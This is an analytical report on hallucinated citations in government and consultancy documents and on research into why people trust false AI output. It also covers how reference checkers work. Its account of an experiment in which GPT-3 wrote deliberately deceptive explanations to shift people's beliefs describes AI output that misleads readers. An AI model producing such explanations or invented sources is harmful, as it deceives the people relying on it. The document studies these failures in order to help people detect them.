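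The minister, Solly Malatsi, called AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation", according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). He withdrew the draft on 26 April. By June the department had suspended two officials while it investigated, and planned to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027.

A private report also made false claims about public bodies. In June 2026 the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on how organisations were using AI. According to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026), Britain's National Health Service, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways and the bank UBS had told the Financial Times that the report described their AI projects incorrectly. GPTZero attributed the errors to hallucination. A reference checker might have missed them because the organisations were real and the false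 claims were about what they had done.

### How the references got in

The Australian letter describes how a late, apparently clerical step can introduce false evidence. A language model asked to complete a half-finished footnote will fill in the missing title, year or publisher with likely words. Crawford had published a book on the rule of law and blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books. A model could have combined such details into a reference to a book that nobody wrote. The retracted PNAS commentary went wrong at the same stage, when its authors asked Copilot to format their references.

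Looking for a source after writing the claim is riskier still. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, told Tuquero that models often invent a reference when they find no exact match, "especially if prompted to support a specific point". Deloitte's Canadian statement that it had used AI to "support" citations is vague enough to include this practice. The invented titles closely match the claims they were cited for, as they might if AI had been asked to support those claims. The staffing plan stated that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective strategy, and cited a paper called "The cost-effectiveness of local recruitment and retention strategies for health workers in Canada". The MAHA report's claim about overprescribed asthma drugs cited "Overprescribing of oral corticosteroids for children with asthma". Real titles also resemble the claims they support, so the match doesn't prove that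 the citations were produced this way.

Dividing the work among several people makes such errors harder to trace. A client that hires a consultant sees the finished text but not the prompts behind it. The Australian department had assessed one AI tool and did not know the team was using others. The Education Accord passed between professors and officials, so each group could suspect the other. The file name of one version of the MAHA report recorded edits on 24, 26 and 27 May, after the report's release, but not who added which reference.

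Officials had time to check the references. Deloitte's Australian report was dated 4 July, and the department published it on 14 August, according to a statement quoted by Region. Newfoundland's staffing plan was public for six months before a reporter looked up its sources. At two minutes per reference, one person could have searched for all 522 in the MAHA report in about 17 hours. No account of these cases describes officials doing so before publication, though press reports would miss the cases where officials did check.

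### Do the findings stand without the sources?

Most of those responsible defended their reports by saying that the references were wrong but the conclusions were sound. HHS said that "the substance of the MAHA report remains the same". Deloitte said much the same of its reports in both countries, and Newfoundland's education minister at the time said the false citations had not affected the Accord's recommendations.

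The MAHA corrections allow a partial test of the defence. If a claim had good support all along, officials should have been able to replace the invented source with a real one and leave the claim alone. Tuquero compared the two versions:

| Claim in the first version | Replacement source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms | A report by KFF, a health-policy organisation, giving 21% and 17% | The real figures fall within the original ranges |
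| Antidepressant advertising was linked to inappropriate requests from parents | A 2006 study using data from 1994 to 2001 | The new text says advertising "is believed to encourage" greater use |
| An estimated 25–40% of mild asthma cases are overprescribed | A study of one insurance programme in Texas | The percentages disappeared |

The defence works for the first claim but not for the asthma claim, whose only figures were removed. The new text reads "There is evidence of overprescription of oral corticosteroids for mild cases of asthma." Harold Farber, the lung specialist named as first author of the invented study, did write the study that replaced it. That study used 2011 to 2015 data from a single programme under Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Farber had already told NOTUS that it would take "a tremendous leap of faith" to apply such results to the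 whole country.

HHS softened its language again in a statement to Stateline, saying that the report raised concerns about "potential overprescription". Over three versions, the claim had changed from a measured share of patients to some evidence, and then to a possibility. A government might campaign against a practice that affects 40% of mild cases, but it would first want to study one that is only possible. Farber said that doctors prescribe asthma drugs both too much and too little, so a general push to cut prescriptions could harm undertreated children. ACAAI, the American college of allergy specialists, rejects the finding that asthma medicines are overprescribed.

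"The findings stand" can mean that the authors would have reached the same conclusion without the false source, which is almost certainly true if they added the source after writing the conclusion. It can also mean that the conclusion still has enough genuine evidence behind it. Adding a source late doesn't show that, and it raises the question of what the authors relied on when they wrote the conclusion. Experts interviewed by Law360 thought the MAHA citations pointed to predetermined conclusions. That suspicion is reasonable, though authors who know a field well also write first and look up the references later.

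Deloitte's defence is fairly strong for the technical part of its Australian report. The team had examined the system's code to see whether its rules could be traced to law and policy, and an invented book does not change what the team found. Separately, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had just found that agencies were unlawfully cancelling payments under the framework, according to Austaxpolicy.

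The defence is weaker where the report relied on published research. According to the journalist's list, Deloitte had cited Carney's article to justify advice on designing the system in separate modules, although the article was about conditions on welfare payments. If so, the citation was misattributed and also did not support the advice, so correcting the title would not be enough. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed what the firm called an "independent review" of the report. The firm also sent the department copies headed "Not for distribution" that marked every change. Publishing those copies would let outsiders judge whether the changes affected the argument.

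The false sources in the Newfoundland report supported claims of varying importance. One supported the statement that respiratory therapists had more work and stress during the pandemic, which few people would dispute. Two supported claims that local recruitment is usually the cheapest approach and that incentives to stay cost less than hiring and training replacements. *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) quotes the health department as saying that the report's long-term value lay in its forecasting model, which the department said the false citations did not affect. But even a sound forecast of how many nurses the province will need would not show that bonuses are a good way to keep them. The department's statement offered no other evidence for the two cost claims.

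An investigator trying to show that a recommendation depended on a false source would start with dated drafts. A recommendation that first appears, or becomes stronger, after the source was added may have been based on it. The investigator would then delete the source and every figure taken from it, and ask someone outside the project whether the remaining evidence still justifies the recommendation. For a cost claim, that means recalculating the savings with real data. If the recalculation shows no savings from bonuses, the recommendation depended on the invented study, whatever its authors believed. The recommendation may still be justified for other reasons, such as fairness to rural patients, and the authors should then give those reasons.

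Malatsi did not use that defence. Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* quotes him as saying that the problem was "not a mere technical issue" because it had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility. He had less to lose than the other governments because his policy was still open for comment and had not taken effect. His decision to scrap the draft does not show that any provision depended on a false source.

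### What the errors cost

| Document | Price | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|
| MAHA report | Not published | At least 18 citations changed |
| Education Accord | About C$755,000 | Removed from the government's website; outside firm hired to check references |
| Newfoundland staffing plan | Nearly C$1.6 million | Full review of citations; no refund announced by November 2025 |
| Australian welfare report | A$440,000 | Report revised; final instalment of A$97,587 to be repaid |
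| South African AI policy | Not published | Draft withdrawn; two officials suspended; about nine months between the first draft and the planned new one |

The Australian case caused a modest, documented harm. The department paid for a report that fell short of professional standards, Deloitte traced the errors to its AI tools in a letter, and the amount in dispute was about 22% of the contract. In South Africa, the withdrawn draft and the delay are also documented, but the link to AI is the minister's inference. The MAHA report and the two Newfoundland documents exposed officials and the public to false evidence, which governments had to spend time correcting. The table lists no patient, pupil or jobseeker who was worse off as a result.

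Some estimates overstate the cost of the errors. The head of Newfoundland's nurses' union told CTV News that the money spent on the staffing plan could have paid for 14 full-time nursing posts for a year, but that figure is based on the price of the whole plan, including any parts that are still useful.

Critics in several cases also said the errors had damaged public trust. Georges Benjamin, the head of the American Public Health Association, told the Post that the MAHA report "should be junked" because nobody could believe what was in it. A public-policy academic quoted by Medicine Hat News (2025) said trust in government was at stake. Both may be right, but neither offered a measurement. Researchers could test the claim by surveying people's trust in official reports before and after such a discovery, or by telling a random half of a sample about the false references. Some loss of trust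 would be justified, because readers had assumed somebody had checked the sources.

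## Has invented evidence changed a public decision?

Invented sources, and in one case an invented football match, have reached officials deciding on sex-education grants, a ban on football supporters, school closures and phones in schools. None of these four cases shows that officials would have decided differently without the false material, although the football ban, in England, comes closest.

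False evidence is decisive if officials would have decided differently without it. As with the government reports, the main clue is whether officials had settled the policy before anyone cited the source. Their reaction to learning that the source is false is a weaker clue, because they may keep the policy for other good reasons or to avoid admitting a mistake.

### Hennepin County v. HHS

The US Congress has funded local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy since 2010, and set aside $101 million for 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), three-quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the rest to testing new ones. Congress gave a separate $35 million to programmes that teach only abstinence.

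On 23 June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications for new grants. Applicants would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which the notices defined as understanding how a healthy body functions. Three days later HHS cancelled the existing grants of 53 of the 66 recipients, according to K-12 Dive. Those grants had two years left to run. South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026) puts the cancelled funding at nearly $70 million.

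Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington State, Planned Parenthood of the Heartland and SIECUS, a sex-education group, sued on 14 July. Along with a request for an injunction, they filed a statement by Kate Talmor about the seven articles that the notices cited on body literacy. According to Talmor, two appeared to be "completely made up", and another three had not appeared in the journals named but had titles similar to those of articles in other journals. If Talmor is right, those three were probably misattributed.

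Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that HHS had used AI, and his opinion doesn't identify who compiled the references. The evidence of hallucination is therefore weaker than for Deloitte's Australian report, where the firm admitted using ChatGPT on its footnotes. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) attributes the counts of two and three to Cooper, but he was quoting Talmor.

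### The test of reasoned decision-making

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US court can block an agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious". This applies if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it. It also applies if the agency's reasoning is too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise. The judge can't substitute his own policy preferences for the agency's. Cooper wrote that HHS was free to favour abstinence, but had to stay within the limits set by Congress and explain its choices.

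A court considers only the reasons an agency gave when it acted. At the hearing, HHS's lawyer said that not all programming had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper rejected this defence because the notices required both.

The test applies to the reasons an agency gives for its decision, not to what persuaded its officials. An agency could fail because of false citations that changed nobody's mind, or pass despite a false citation if its other reasons were good enough. So even a ruling based entirely on the seven articles would not have shown that they caused the policy.

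In fact the articles played a very small part. Cooper gave them one sentence and a supporting quotation in a 61-page opinion. He had several larger objections:

- HHS told grantees not to "normalize" sexual activity among minors but did not define the term. Hennepin County could not tell whether its programme was still allowed to discuss teenagers having sex.
- Unchallenged evidence in the case indicated that abstinence-only teaching is generally ineffective at delaying sex or reducing pregnancy. The notices did not address this.
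- HHS faulted King County for failing to warn teenagers about risks of birth control that included later infertility, although a large body of evidence contradicts that risk.
- The notices cut the length of grants from five years to two and gave bonus points to applicants who had never held one. HHS did not acknowledge that it had previously considered shorter grants inadequate.

All these objections would stand without the sentence about the articles. The body-literacy requirement would still fail too, because HHS itself had admitted a "near absence" of standards for teaching the subject. Even seven genuine articles might not have helped, because for the larger share of the money HHS needed a programme that had already worked and that grantees could repeat. Cooper noted this apparent conflict with the law but did not need to resolve it.

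The articles probably did not produce the policy. HHS had issued similar restrictions in July 2025, including the one on "normalizing" teenage sexual activity, and had already used the term "body literacy". Another judge struck those restrictions down that October, finding them vague and unexplained. HHS's lawyer told Cooper that the agency had changed direction "because of the incoming administration". The requirement to teach body literacy was new in 2026, so the articles could have influenced it, and dated drafts of the policy could show whether they did.

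### What the injunction stopped

Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (19 August 2026) barred HHS from carrying out the policy until a final ruling. The ban covers both notices, but HHS can invite applications again under its earlier guidelines. A preliminary injunction depends on who is likely to win and whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, so it does not settle the case.

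Cooper left the grants cancelled because he was unsure he had the power to restore them. The Tucker Act sends contract claims against the government for more than $10,000 to a different court, the Court of Federal Claims, and judges disagree about whether grant agreements like these count as contracts. Cooper thought the grantees might eventually win this point, but if he restored the grants and was wrong, the government might be unable to recover the money. SIECUS had a stronger argument for staying in his court because it had no agreement with the government, but it had not shown irreparable harm.

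HealthDay's headline is therefore misleading, because the ruling did not spare the existing grants. Crosscheck also overstates the ruling by describing it as a finding that HHS had based its policy on non-existent citations.

The cancellations mainly harmed the grantees. Planned Parenthood of the Heartland had begun laying off staff, and King County expected three years of research to be largely wasted. *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026) reported that Children's Aid, a New York organisation outside the lawsuit, lost a grant worth $936,700 a year. But according to the cancellation letters, some of the recipients' teaching materials normalised teenage sex and were not age-appropriate. The passages Cooper quotes from the letters do not rely on the seven articles, so these losses are not documented harms from a hallucination.

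HHS disputes that its policy was unlawful. Its *Defendants' Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that Congress left the choice of recipients to the agency, and that the notices were not final decisions because nobody had yet received or been refused a new grant. It also argues that a new policy has to be reasonable but need not be better than the old one. That part of the argument does not mention the seven articles, although the court already had Talmor's statement. HHS did not answer The Washington Post's request for comment, according to HealthDay.

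The two sides then began arguing about whether HHS must hold the programme's money while the case continues. The grantees filed a motion on 2 September and HHS responded on 11 September. The grantees' reply of 16 September is the latest filing in Georgetown Law's case tracker (2026), which shows no ruling on the motion and no appeal.

### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters

West Midlands Police argued for excluding supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, in Birmingham, on 6 November 2025. In a report to the city council's Safety Advisory Group, which was considering the ban, the force referred to a match between Maccabi and West Ham United that had never happened, according to Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence*. The supporters were kept out of the Aston Villa match.

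The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, and an assistant chief constable initially told MPs that the error came from a Google search. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision* reports that Guildford had repeatedly denied to Parliament that the force had used AI. He later corrected the account in a letter to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, saying the error came from Microsoft Copilot. His admission makes the hallucination much better established here than in the HHS case.

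The committee reported in February 2026 that the police had used "false information" from AI to support their claim that the supporters were "high risk", according to The JC's *West Midlands Police used false information created by AI to justify ban*. Harris (2026), in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*, reports that Copilot led to other inaccurate evidence besides the invented match. Sky News had also found discrepancies in how the force presented what Amsterdam police told it about unrest around a Maccabi match there in 2024.

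The MPs also found that the force had shown "confirmation bias". Senior officers ignored facts that contradicted their view and failed to consult local Jews, according to JNS's *UK lawmakers confirm cops used AI false data to ban Israelis* (2026). If officers already believed that the supporters were dangerous, they would probably have recommended a ban without the invented match, citing the events in Amsterdam instead.

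The advisory group may have been easier to sway. Its members had to rely on the police for much of their information, and a match against another English club could have seemed especially relevant. For a letter to the Home Secretary, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, reviewed documentation from the group's meetings on 7 and 16 October. Minutes or recordings could show whether anyone raised the West Ham match and whether it changed anyone's view. If the group had already accepted the police's account of Amsterdam, removing the West Ham example would probably have made little difference.

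Maccabi's supporters lost the chance to attend. The committee's chair also criticised the police for their lack of concern about the ban's effect on the Jewish community, The JC reports. Guildford lost his job over the affair. The ban and the false evidence are both well documented. The invented match may have contributed to the ban, but there is no proof that the ban depended on it.

### Tromsø's school plan

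In early 2025 Tromsø, a municipality in northern Norway, proposed reorganising its kindergartens and schools. The case in Tromsø kommune's *Strukturdokument* (2025) begins with underused buildings and the burden of maintaining them. In March 2025 the local newspaper iTromsø revealed that the report supporting the proposal contained false sources, probably generated by AI (iTromsø, 2026).

The municipality's chief executive, Stig Tore Johnsen, admitted that staff had used AI to help prepare the evidence. The municipality halted its public consultation, and Kari Henriksen, the director responsible for education, stepped down, according to Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø*.

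The consulting firm PwC reviewed the case and found no basis for claiming that the invented sources had affected the proposal's conclusion. It pointed out that the municipal council had already adopted principles favouring fewer, larger schools. The council did so on 27 October 2021 (Tromsø kommune, 2021), more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

The date is strong evidence that AI did not create the general policy, but weaker evidence about the details, because a preference for fewer schools doesn't determine which ones should close. iTromsø built its own AI detector and concluded that central parts of the report were generic AI text without local analysis, though a detector's result needs support from other evidence.

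After a long series of complaints, the newspaper won a decision that Norway's freedom-of-information law covers chat logs, and received several hundred pages of them. It reports that the logs showed poor control over the use of ChatGPT. Such logs could also show whether staff chose a closure before asking ChatGPT for sources to support it, or after reading its answer.

The discovery of the false sources interrupted the consultation, which prolonged the uncertainty for families and made extra work for officials. This is a modest documented harm even if the sources had no effect on the plan. But the municipality stopped the process before the sources could contribute to a final decision.

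### Alaska's phone policy

In 2024 Alaska's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, used generative AI while drafting a resolution on restricting phones in schools. The news outlet Alaska Beacon reported that four of the six citations in the published draft were to studies that did not exist. Bishop said she had noticed the mistake and sent corrected citations to the state education board before it voted. The board adopted the resolution, which asked her department to write a model policy.

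If the board members had read the corrections, their vote suggests that they did not need the invented studies to reach their decision. This is inconclusive, because the Beacon found that some errors remained in the corrected version. There were also other reasons to support restrictions, which several states were already adopting. No pupil or school was shown to be worse off because of the false citations.

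### Causes, decoration and near misses

The HHS references seem to have been added mainly to make a policy that officials already wanted look better supported. Alaska's case is similar, although Bishop caught at least some of the errors before the vote. The false sources in Tromsø and in South Africa's draft AI policy were discovered before a final decision. In the West Midlands, the invented match strengthened the case for a ban that the police already favoured, but its effect on the advisory group is still unknown.

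Invented evidence that did not shape a decision can still affect the outcome by discouraging opposition. A small organisation that doubts a new grant condition may decide not to challenge it after seeing seven apparently scientific articles cited in support. Hennepin County and its fellow plaintiffs had the lawyers and the motive to check the articles.

These cases are also a poor sample of public decisions. A ban on football supporters or a plan to close schools attracts journalists and angry residents, who have good reason to examine the evidence. An invented source could more easily change a routine decision, such as one on a small grant or a planning application, where the official has no strong view beforehand and nobody else checks the reference.

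## Why do people fail to notice false outputs?

Most people who pass on a false output could have checked it. They miss the error partly because they tend to trust a machine's advice, and partly because checking takes time and usually finds no error. Explanations and citations can make a false answer more convincing. Experience helps, but in one experiment very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the images for which a supposed AI gave them wrong advice.

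### Following a machine's advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In summer 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested for it in 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual resources. A randomly chosen half received the original recommendations, and the rest received versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

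In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), physicians who received the original LLM advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered scores on them by about 28 points.

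The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. In another trial by the same team, 58 physicians scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources, according to LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy below its baseline.

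Doctors can also agree with a wrong AI suggestion by coincidence. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 consultations with a simulated patient. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overall, doctors listed a correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

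People may follow wrong advice from a colleague as readily as wrong advice from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced participants' accuracy under either label.

Evidence from real care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a statistical classifier could not tell the notes of doctors assisted by a chatbot from those of unassisted doctors. This suggests the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison did not test how they responded to wrong assessments, and in the Kenyan clinics, clinicians' final notes sometimes reflected harmful advice.

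### Confident wording and false explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well people can judge an answer from its wording. Participants read answers and explanations by three models, all now old, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one would have the higher rating about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities achieved 75–78%, so their explanations left out useful information about how reliable the answers were.

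Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The words "I am not sure" lowered their confidence considerably, but hallucinations come without such expressions of doubt.

An explanation can also make a false verdict more persuasive. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. Some participants also saw explanations. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

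A wrong AI verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI's explanation described a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh, the kind of detail that makes a false claim sound researched. For false headlines, false explanations were less convincing when their reasoning did not support the verdict.

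The researchers had GPT-3, a very old model, write these explanations and kept only the better ones, so the experiment measures how persuasive a good false explanation can be rather than how persuasive hallucinations are on average. Newer models write more fluently, which could make their false explanations harder to resist. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias.

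The preprint of Danry's *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) appears to contain an error of this kind. It classes the sample trivia item "The black box in a plane is black" as true. It labels GPT-3's explanation that the box has matte black paint as honest, and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange. This may be a slip in a table, and it didn't affect the main results, but the researchers say they checked each explanation independently.

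### Citations and familiar names

Citations can increase trust even when they have nothing to do with the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate how much they trusted the replies. Each participant saw replies with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted replies with random citations more than replies with none, though less than replies with relevant citations. They trusted replies with five citations no more than replies with one.

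Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 replies, or 9.8%. Even moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check. Participants who checked tended to trust the reply less, perhaps because they were already suspicious.

Reading the cited text does not always help people notice false outputs. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that retrieves passages from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether each cited passage supported that answer, and could then change their own.

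CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no cited passage supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

Those numbers are small, and the questions with passages that looked supportive may have been harder. But the passages were real, so grounding a model in real sources doesn't remove the problem. A passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer it doesn't establish.

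Real names may reassure readers in a similar way. Some of the misattributed references in *Testing Our Foundations* credit prominent computing-education researchers. A reviewer in that field would probably recognise the names and have less reason to look up the cited paper. Neither Ding's experiment nor Chanda's tested the effect of familiar names, however.

### Does expertise protect?

Dratsch and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of radiologists by experience, in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that they said came from a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions all correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

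| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give a correct rating, but it was still wrong more than half the time. Part of each drop in accuracy reflects the loss of correct help, because the comparison is with correct suggestions rather than no suggestions.

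Feeling knowledgeable does not help people notice false outputs as much as experience does. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants who rated themselves as more expert were no better at judging the models' answers. In Danry's experiment, people who said they knew more about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a false explanation.

Knowing about hallucination may not be enough to catch a false output either. An AI tool added a false reference to Topaz's own commentary on the subject. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that he routinely used such tools for grammar and formatting. His general knowledge of the risk did not tell him which reference was false, and he had little reason to expect a tool that was tidying his prose to add one.

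The audit by Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cited invented works were less experienced, which suggests that experts are less likely to be fooled. Bove concludes that they are no less likely, but relies on individual stories, which can't establish that. Some of the difference in the audit may arise because newer researchers use chatbots more, rather than because they are worse at spotting errors. Inexperience also matters more than it used to, because by 2025 the authors who cited invented works had caught up with their peers in output and were adding many more papers to the literature.

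Expertise in AI has not prevented the problem. Sakai and colleagues found invented references in nearly 300 papers at conferences where many authors study language models for a living. An expert is most likely to notice an invented paper in a small field where they know all the real ones, but few people know every paper they might cite from a neighbouring field.

### The cost of checking

People often decide that an answer isn't worth checking. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI tools said they put in less effort when they were short of time or the stakes were low. "When I am rushing, I am more mindless," one said. Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

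A reference list shows why skipping the check can seem sensible. Suppose an author needs two minutes to look up each reference, or 100 minutes for a list of 50. If a share *r* of references are invented and they are spread at random, then

chance of at least one invented reference = 1 − (1 − r)^50

average checking time per invented reference = 2 minutes / r

| Share invented | Chance that the list contains at least one | Checking time per invented reference |
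|---|---|---|
| 20%, near the lowest rate in early chatbot experiments | Almost 100% | 10 minutes |
| 1.91%, Zhao and colleagues' estimate for SSRN | 62% | 1¾ hours |
| 0.27%, their estimate for PubMed Central | 13% | About 12 hours |

At the lowest rate, an author who checks the whole list has an 87% chance of finding no invented references. The true chance is higher, because some papers contain several invented references and most contain none. These figures are averages that include authors who never used a chatbot, so an author who took the whole list from a chatbot's memory should expect a result closer to the first row.

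Spot checks are less likely to catch errors when errors are rare. Looking up ten of the 50 references would have a 92% chance of catching at least one invented reference if there were ten, but only a 20% chance if there were one. The author also does all the checking, while much of the benefit goes to readers and librarians.

Better models can therefore lead people to check less. Someone who has checked 200 references and found them all genuine will reasonably expect the next to be genuine. Even people who keep checking may become worse at it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so the effort needed to verify very accurate output can rise. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) adds that people also get worse at detection the longer they have to monitor.

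The evidence that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare comes from general research on inspection and monitoring. Errors appeared in half of the cases in Qazi's trial and in 30% of the main set in Dratsch's, and neither trial varied the error rate. If rarity has the same effect on clinicians, they may miss a larger share of errors in practice, where errors are less common, than in these trials.

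### Warnings, training and interface design

Physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The training may have helped, but the trial can't show by how much because every participant had received it.

Adding a warning for each case had a measurable effect. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious, deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of three other language models' assessments.

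*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports in its abstract that physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models. The traffic light probably helped more than the benchmark figure, because it showed which recommendations to doubt, but the trial tested them only together. The traffic light would help less with a mistake that all the models shared.

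Changing a model's wording can help people judge its answers without improving their decisions. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that expressed doubt only when the model's internal confidence was low. Participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A doctor or a researcher with access to a library could do more with the same warning. Constant warnings, like those in Li's experiment with learners, don't show which answers are more doubtful.

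Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on healthy food choices in which limiting access to the AI's recommendations reduced over-reliance, though participants found it more demanding. Deciding first does not fully prevent the problem. Chanda's physicians always answered first, yet they gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers when CORA disagreed and was wrong.

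Some designs increase confidence more than accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made while carrying it out. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not stop biased AI advice from making clinicians less accurate.

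*Trusting the Tool* points out that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Chanda's team tried to make checking easy by highlighting the relevant sentences in each passage. But the physicians still had to judge whether those sentences established the answer or only concerned the same disease, which required much of the knowledge needed to answer the question themselves.

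## Which checks catch false outputs, and what do they miss?

Software can find most fabricated references, but it also flags many genuine ones, so a person has to check every flag. It is less reliable at judging whether a real source supports a claim. Grounding and abstention, which change how a model answers, make false statements rarer but don't eliminate them. Checks by people, such as a doctor's signature on a note, catch some errors, but there is less evidence on how many they miss.

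### How a reference checker works

İlter sets out the corrected audit of 50 survey papers as an algorithm. Most reference checkers follow a similar sequence:

1. Extract each reference and split it into title, authors, year and identifiers. Authors' source files are safer for this than PDFs.
2. Look up the identifier, such as a DOI, and compare the title in the record with the cited title.
3. If no identifier confirms the reference, search for it in databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex.
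4. Score how closely the titles match, based on how many characters would have to change to turn one into the other. İlter's software accepts a score of 85% or more, treats 50% to 85% as a partial match, and rejects anything lower.
5. Compare the authors' surnames for the references still in doubt.
6. Flag mismatches and missing works for a person to check. A failed database query should count as "not checked", because it is no evidence that the work doesn't exist.

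İlter's software confirmed 93% of 9,281 references automatically. Its first pass listed 49 as possible fabrications, but only five were. It missed eight other fabrications, classing them as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real papers. Comparing authors helped only a little, since only four of the 67 references with a matching title but different authors were fabricated.

One fabricated entry used the identifier of a real 2023 paper, Self-Refine, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. İlter had to read the entries to find such cases.

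### Five tools on the same references

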